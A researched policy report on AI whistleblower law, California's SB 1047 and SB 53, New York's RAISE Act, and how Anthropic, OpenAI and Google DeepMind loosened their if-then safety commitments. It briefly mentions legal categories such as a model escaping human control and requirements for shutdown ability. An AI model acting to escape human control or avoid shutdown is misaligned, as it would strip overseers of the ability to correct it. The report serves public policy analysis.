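Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that a whistleblower whose information leads to SEC sanctions of more than $1 million may receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. On a $20 million penalty, that is $2 million to $6 million, which could make up for a good deal of lost equity. But the SEC's awards fell steeply in the 2025 financial year, to $60 million.

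The SEC is also an awkward place to report a dangerous model, because its rules concern violations of securities law. An employee who thinks a safety test was inadequate would have to argue that the company had misled investors about the test.

### Dangerous but legal

Suppose that in 2024 a researcher in San Francisco found that a new model gave useful help with making a nerve agent, and her managers decided to release it anyway. No American statute prohibited the release. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, so it would probably not have protected her if she had reported the decision. New York's law also covers reports of serious dangers to public health and safety. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this difference as especially important for AI, because new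 risks often involve no violation of the law. It adds that California's law does not protect contractors, whom developers often hire to test models.

Reporting a problem inside the company can be risky too. The Supreme Court has held that a person who complains to an employer but not to the SEC is not protected by the main federal law against retaliation in securities cases. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies, cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The share could be this high simply because nearly everyone complains to a manager first, so it does not prove that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting.

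Even with a good law, an employee may struggle to prove why she lost her job. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He has said the company earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

### What California's SB 53 added

California partly closed the gap with SB 53, a law on transparency and catastrophic risk that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and from punishing them for reporting it. The protection applies even if nobody has broken the law, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

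The law also helps staff who have no safety role. It requires the largest developers to follow the safety policies they publish and forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking a published safety policy can therefore violate the law, and any employee may report that violation under the older statute.

If a dispute reaches court, a covered employee must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, according to the text on FindLaw. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, but not with an executive whom the report accuses.

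These protections cover only dangers that threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping human control. A huge cyberattack would not count if a person directed the model to carry it out. The Institute for Law & AI worries that staff who cannot estimate the casualties or damage will keep quiet.

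It is unclear who counts as safety staff. The law covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That might include everyone in information security or only a small team, and a court may have to decide. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts were broader. The bill's sponsor later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

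The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a company with that revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat because she can win damages and legal fees. But even a successful report may achieve little if the developer has broken no law, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene. SB 53 protects reports to managers and government but not to the press, so it gives staff much less than the fourth principle of the 2024 letter would.

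### Congress and the European Union

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, blamed AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging disclosures to the government, which connects the bill fairly directly to the OpenAI dispute. The bill would protect reports of security vulnerabilities and of a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. An employee could report to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, and if the company retaliated, she could get her job back and double her lost pay.

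Twenty-two organisations have backed the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*), but it was still in committee in June 2026 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that a law built around public health might still not cover more unusual risks, such as AI that is very good at persuading people.

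European employees already have broader rights. They can report confidentially to the AI Office, and the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive also covers contractors and can protect relatives who suffer retaliation. The directive protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public faces imminent danger, which is close to what the signers of the 2024 letter wanted. It applies only to breaches of EU law, but the AI Act now requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks, so an employee who sees a serious danger ignored can often report it as a breach.

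### The policies companies have published

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing some of these protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. When AIWI campaigned in 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish a whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. The three-page original gave the legal department, whose job is to defend the company, a central role in handling complaints. A 13-page version published in January 2026 makes AI safety a separate category of complaint and gives the compliance team the coordinating role. OpenAI also promises in it to acknowledge a report within two business days and send an update within 30. AIWI judged that the new version fully or partly met eight of the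 group's 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. The policy still offers no appeal, and it does not make clear that an employee could enforce its promises in court. Anthropic, without pressure from a scandal, has published a policy on reporting breaches of its own safety rules.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, scored nine companies' policies from 0 to 10. The table shows the five highest overall scores and three of the 29 items they are based on.

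| | Overall | Exceptions to secrecy and non-disparagement agreements | Protection for going public | Measuring whether the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a company could score zero for a good practice it had not disclosed. It also relied partly on the companies' own survey answers. Google scored higher than OpenAI without having published its full policy, so a Google employee's family or lawyer could not check the policy behind the score. A policy is also only part of how a company treats its critics. Meta scored reasonably well while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000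 penalty for each breach.

### Whether staff trust the channels

There is little public evidence on this. *Call on AI Companies*, the appeal that launched AIWI's campaign, reports that many of the current and former insiders interviewed did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using them. The appeal does not report how common these views are, and a group that campaigns for whistleblowers is likely to hear from people with grievances.

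A company could survey its staff anonymously to find out whether they feel able to raise safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute suggests, as good practice, that at least 70% should agree that they can do so without fear. Yet all nine companies scored zero for tracking measures such as retaliation, the share of reports made anonymously and the satisfaction of those who made them. AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey for staff at six developers to find out what they know about the reporting channels and what stops them from speaking up. Respondents do not have to name their employer, which may make them more candid but will make it harder to tell which companies' channels they distrust.

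## California's two AI safety bills and New York's RAISE Act

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Most of the companies it would have covered opposed it, while more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies and follow them, and New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act. Several companies that had fought SB 1047 accepted the later laws.

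### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and probably no model then on the market had reached it. The bill also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further on additional data).

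The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on a power grid. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan explaining how the model would be tested. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer would have been barred from releasing it.

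An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer who bought enough of it to train a covered model.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could have sought damages and a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum fine would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Developers had a duty to take "reasonable care", so they would not have been liable for every disaster involving their models. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would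 have considered how good its safety plan was, how faithfully it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of its competitors.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop a release that broke the rules. This came close to a veto, although there was no licensing system.

### The objections

Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In a letter circulated by the start-up investor Y Combinator, more than 130 start-up founders claimed that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

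OpenAI objected mainly to California, rather than the federal government, making the rules. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological and nuclear dangers are matters of national security, which federal agencies understand better, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It was content for states to deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, since OpenAI mentioned the safety plans and a proposed state board only to argue that federal agencies should do such work. SB 1047 would have given way to any federal law that preempted it, but Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by late 2026.

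Meta was mainly concerned about open models. It lets anyone download its Llama models, and a person who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Under SB 1047, Meta would have had to take reasonable care that such altered copies did not pose an unreasonable risk either. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and a mandate to meet "standards that don't exist", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. Both complaints had some substance. There was no accepted test of whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. That last fact, however, is also a reason to take more care before releasing it. (The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled.)

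Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open software and models, shared Meta's concern about open models. They endorsed the goal of responsible development but feared the bill would harm the open-source community.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a much longer list of objections on 2 August. It argued that the bill would burden start-ups, unconstitutionally interfere with trade between states and duplicate existing criminal law. Making a bioweapon is already a crime, but that law punishes whoever makes the weapon and gives AI developers little reason to prevent it.

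Some of the firm's other arguments were weaker. It called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless because many AI start-ups had raised more than that, but a start-up that raises $100 million rarely spends it all on training one model. It also warned that three existing models exceeded the computing threshold for fine-tuning, but its figures were for the models' original training. Its objection about cost was stronger, since the bill at that stage set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

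### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee that it did not support SB 1047 as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It wanted the state to require a safety plan from each large developer but not decide what the plan contained. Under its proposal, the state would act before a disaster only against companies that failed to publish or carry out a plan, lied about it or created an imminent danger. After a disaster, a developer whose inadequate plan had contributed to the harm would share the liability, even if a criminal had misused its model.

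Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its executives had spent months drafting its safety policy, then found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. Liability would give companies an incentive to find out what works. But a company cannot pay damages that exceed its worth, so the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak for the largest risks, and checks beforehand matter more for those.

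Legislators amended the bill on 15 August. Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | The bill as passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Partly met: most large fines required harm or imminent danger, but courts could order compliance earlier |
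| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in liability | Met |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Met in name: an existing agency and a nine-member board took over some of its work |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Met |
| Drop rules on uniform prices for computing and models | Met |
| Exempt cheaper fine-tuning | Met, with a $10 million threshold |
| Drop identity checks on customers who rent computing power | Not met |
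| Narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Not met |

These changes had other causes besides Anthropic. Investors had also attacked the perjury clause, and Wiener had already said at Y Combinator in July that he was open to dropping the new regulator.

In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign. It considered compliance feasible for companies like itself. It also doubted that Congress would act in time, answering an argument OpenAI made the same day. It warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval, so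 "harder incentives" such as liability seemed important.

Other critics were less impressed by the amendments. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called them "more about optics than substance", and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's design. Eight Californian members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it.

### The employees who supported the bill

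On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. Three of the four employers opposed the bill, and Anthropic had stopped short of endorsing it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI. Keele risked less than most, because Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had said in August that California should probably pass the bill.

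The signers in 2024 asked for a law that their employers were lobbying against, whereas employees had used the Project Maven letter to ask their employer to change its own conduct. No company is known to have changed its position in the three weeks before the veto. By September the legislature had already voted and the companies had published their views, so the statement could influence only Newsom. It counted current and former staff together, so its total is a poor measure of support inside any one company.

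Dissent had more effect on the text of the bill. In June 2024 an Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections, shortly after the right-to-warn letter and the revelations about OpenAI's exit agreements. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she had helped add them because insiders reported feeling muzzled. The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about these protections in their long letters to legislators. Anthropic objected that the wording could encourage spurious complaints that leaked its intellectual property.

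Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded to the company in a separate letter in late August. They wrote that they had resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems" (DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*). They also pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill.

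Kokotajlo told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India access to an OpenAI model without the approval that the companies' safety process required. He thought SB 1047 would have stopped this or led an employee to report it promptly. But the model was reportedly an early GPT-4, which probably used less computing power than the bill's threshold. If so, most of the bill's duties would not have applied.

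### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost instead of the danger they posed. He argued that a small, specialised model might be more dangerous than a large one, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that the bill took no account of whether a model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

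Newsom did not object to state regulation. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He thus rejected OpenAI's central argument, although OpenAI got the result it wanted. He did not mention the fines or the whistleblower protections, but he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In May he had warned that the state could endanger its position if it regulated too much. The industry's opposition may therefore have mattered more than his message suggests.

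### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency and incident reporting, and discussed independent evaluation. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

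The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out what they must do:

- publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with a justification;
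- publish a report on each new model no later than its release, including a summary of the risk assessments and of any part that outsiders played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

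Under the law, firms below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but their model reports need only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law also protects some whistleblowers, though fewer than SB 1047 would have covered.

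SB 53 defines a reportable incident much more narrowly than the 2024 bill, SB 1047, did. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a covered model if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft generally counts only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a company's most powerful model, and the company would not have to tell the state under this rule if nobody had been hurt yet.

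### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December, days after President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. The agreed version drops the ban on risky releases and follows SB 53 in most respects, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It is stricter about incidents, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The law takes effect on 1 January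 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025, with agreed changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations with over $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care; publish with redactions | Developer decides the content, publishes it and must follow it | As in SB 53 |
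| Ability to shut models down | Required | Dropped | Not required |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Dropped | Dropped before signing |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | Dropped | Not required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Checks on customers renting computing power | Yes | Dropped | Not required |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

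For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. The maximum under either of the later laws is $1 million.

### Where the companies stood on the later laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that powerful AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or agreed to work with the federal body that tests AI models. The final law partly met this request by letting the state recognise equivalent federal rules, a provision OpenAI welcomed after Newsom signed the bill.

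Meta called the signed law a positive step. Google itself said little about it publicly, but TechNet, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Andreessen Horowitz found some of the provisions thoughtful but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. It later helped fund a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums) that campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly.

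In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature had passed as too broad and thought its fines could endanger smaller companies. But Anthropic supported the version Hochul signed, even though it kept the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic had considered too short in 2024. OpenAI also welcomed the signed version, while repeating that it would prefer a single national standard. This was a considerable change from August 2024, when OpenAI had said states should leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government.

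In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, admitted that the wording was ambiguous, and said it was confident that it complied with the law. Such disputes show that SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding, but that a company can reduce its legal duties by writing vaguer promises.

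### Did the companies object to the duties or the drafting?

The companies' behaviour suggests that they accept transparency but resist liability and any government power to stop a release. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that sponsored both Californian bills, said in 2024 that the industry was worried about liability, which was "alien to tech". The provisions that disappeared in 2025 fit this explanation well. The remaining provisions added little burden for the leading developers, since 16 companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks.

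Anthropic is a less clear case, because in 2024 it wanted companies to be liable after a catastrophe and resisted detailed rules beforehand. Yet it endorsed SB 53, which contains none of the "harder incentives" it had considered important a year earlier. It may have preferred a modest law to no law. But in its endorsement it also criticised SB 1047 for "prescriptive technical mandates", a harsher judgement of the bill than the one it gave Newsom in August 2024. Parts of the industry resisted even transparency requirements. Two trade groups opposed SB 53, and three more wanted further amendments.

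Defenders of the companies could reasonably argue that SB 1047 was badly drafted and that the later laws are better. The 2024 bill would have required auditors to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care when the industry had no settled practice for comparison. Its definition of critical harm ended with an open category of "other grave harms". SB 53 has tighter definitions and exempts smaller firms from most of its requirements.

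Poor drafting does not explain all the cuts. Newsom's main complaint was that SB 1047 selected models by size, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and still ignores how customers use a model. An earlier draft of SB 53 postponed audits until 2030, which would have given auditors more than four years to agree on standards, but legislators removed the audits anyway. They also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, although the lower fine did not make the bill clearer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were meant to "address opposition concerns".

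## Promises to pause: company safety policies and how they were loosened

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety policies that they write themselves. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, two years before the law, and promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar policies. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

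### How an if-then commitment works

These policies rest on what the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability, the company must delay training or release until matching safeguards are in place. Such a promise requires little of the company until the danger appears, so it is easier to make than a promise to slow down now.

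Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". In 2023 its existing models needed only the second level, ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, compared with what that person could do using a search engine or a textbook. The rule worked in four steps:

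1. Anthropic tested its models at least every three months, and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. (This measure counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power.)
2. The tests had to give early warning. A model that passed was supposed to be at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous ability.
3. If a model failed, Anthropic had to secure it against theft by most attackers other than governments. Before releasing it, the company also had to show that expert testers could not get seriously dangerous help from it.
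4. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause.

If a model passed the tests, Anthropic could train with up to four times as much effective compute before testing again. It did not expect the dangerous ability to appear before six times as much, so the next test would come in time.

The margin was hard to establish in practice. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to show the margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. Its latest round of tests had also finished three days late. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval between rounds of tests to six months.

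Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. About a week before it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued, perhaps rightly, that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to find a way round the safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy.

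### The OpenAI, Google and Seoul versions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several fields. OpenAI would not release a model still rated high or critical after safeguards, but it would stop developing the model only if the rating was still critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the scale to two levels, high and critical. A high-risk model needs safeguards before release, and a critical-risk model also needs them during development. The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks.

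Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. It defined "critical capability levels" and required tests meant to give warning before a model reached them. If the warning came before the safeguards were ready, Google could put the model on hold or respond in other ways, such as designing more precise tests. In February 2025, the month it dropped its weapons pledge, Google added that it might not adopt the safeguards unless other developers adopted similar ones.

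At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below an intolerable level. On its face, this was the strongest of the promises, and it made no exception for a company whose rivals were careless. But the companies defined the intolerable level themselves, and nobody could enforce the agreement. There was already some reason for doubt, since Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given the British government's testers access to their models.

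### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 revision states that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

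The reasoning is about marginal risk, the harm that one more product adds. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from a competitor's chatbot, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same request. The argument is weaker if the two models are good at different things, or if many people who would misuse OpenAI's model would never find the competitor's.

If every company had such a clause, the others could lower their safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. Plausible candidates for that company include xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all received failing grades in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It is also unclear which safeguards are "comparable". Mistral replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open models, whose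 business customers can add their own controls.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics such as Max Tegmark, the institute's president, attacked OpenAI's revision at the time. But the clause did not lead OpenAI to neglect testing. The institute's 2026 index ranked the company first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and use of outside testers.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy stated that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The 2024 revision kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what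 the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, the first being that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results persuaded few people.

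The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on safety and were prioritising competitiveness. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards. The research organisation RAND had said that securing a model against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

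In some circumstances, it still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue this | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
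| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The last row matters most because companies are most tempted to skip precautions in a close race. The second promise could help if companies could check each other's safeguards, since each would know that its own caution would lead others to be cautious. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

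In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which had never been in doubt, and it did delay training later that year. The 2023 policy had gone further by stating when Anthropic would have to pause, so that outsiders could complain if it did not.

### Would one company's pause help?

Anthropic's main argument is that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone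 without regulation. If Anthropic paused alone, it would be like the firm in the earlier two-firm example that tests while its rival does not.

But that example shows only that pausing alone is bad for the company. The effect on everyone else depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's next models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a less careful rival's carry 3%. Pausing would remove Anthropic's 1%, so it would make the world less safe only if it raised the rival's risk above about 4%. This could happen if researchers and customers moved to the rival, or if Anthropic's safety research had been protecting everybody. The rival's risk could also fall, because it would have less reason to rush with one fewer competitor. Nobody knows how large these effects would be, and a company that would lose money by pausing has a financial interest in concluding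 that a pause would make the world less safe.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the danger as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies another reason to loosen them. The point applies even if each decision is reasonable by itself. Anthropic's original policy was supposed to start the opposite process, a "race to the top" in which companies would copy each other's precautions.

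### What employees said

The best-known defences from inside Anthropic came from its leaders. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison weakens this defence, because Odysseus had himself tied to the mast knowing he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens.

No employee is publicly known to have resigned specifically over OpenAI's clause or Anthropic's rewrite. The closest case is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at the two companies. Coxon said both were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). Critics said something similar about the rewrite, but Coxon left more than six months after it.

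Employees' silence is weak evidence that they approved. Some probably found the argument about rivals convincing, and many owned shares that would have lost value in a pause. It is also hard to organise opposition around a promise about future models, as it is around the EU's definition of "high-risk" AI.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to show ordinary staff its unredacted risk reports and to protect people who report breaches of the policy. This gives employees some help in objecting, but they can only report breaches of requirements that remain in the policy. A researcher who saw the company train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could have called that a breach in 2025, but by March 2026 she would often have had to argue that it was unwise instead.

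### The accusation of a broken promise

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic could answer that it had always called the policy a "living document" and had followed its own procedure for changing it. That is correct under the rules, but people had relied on the promise to pause when they took jobs at Anthropic or defended the company to legislators. Few of them would have been impressed by a promise that Anthropic would drop once pausing became expensive.

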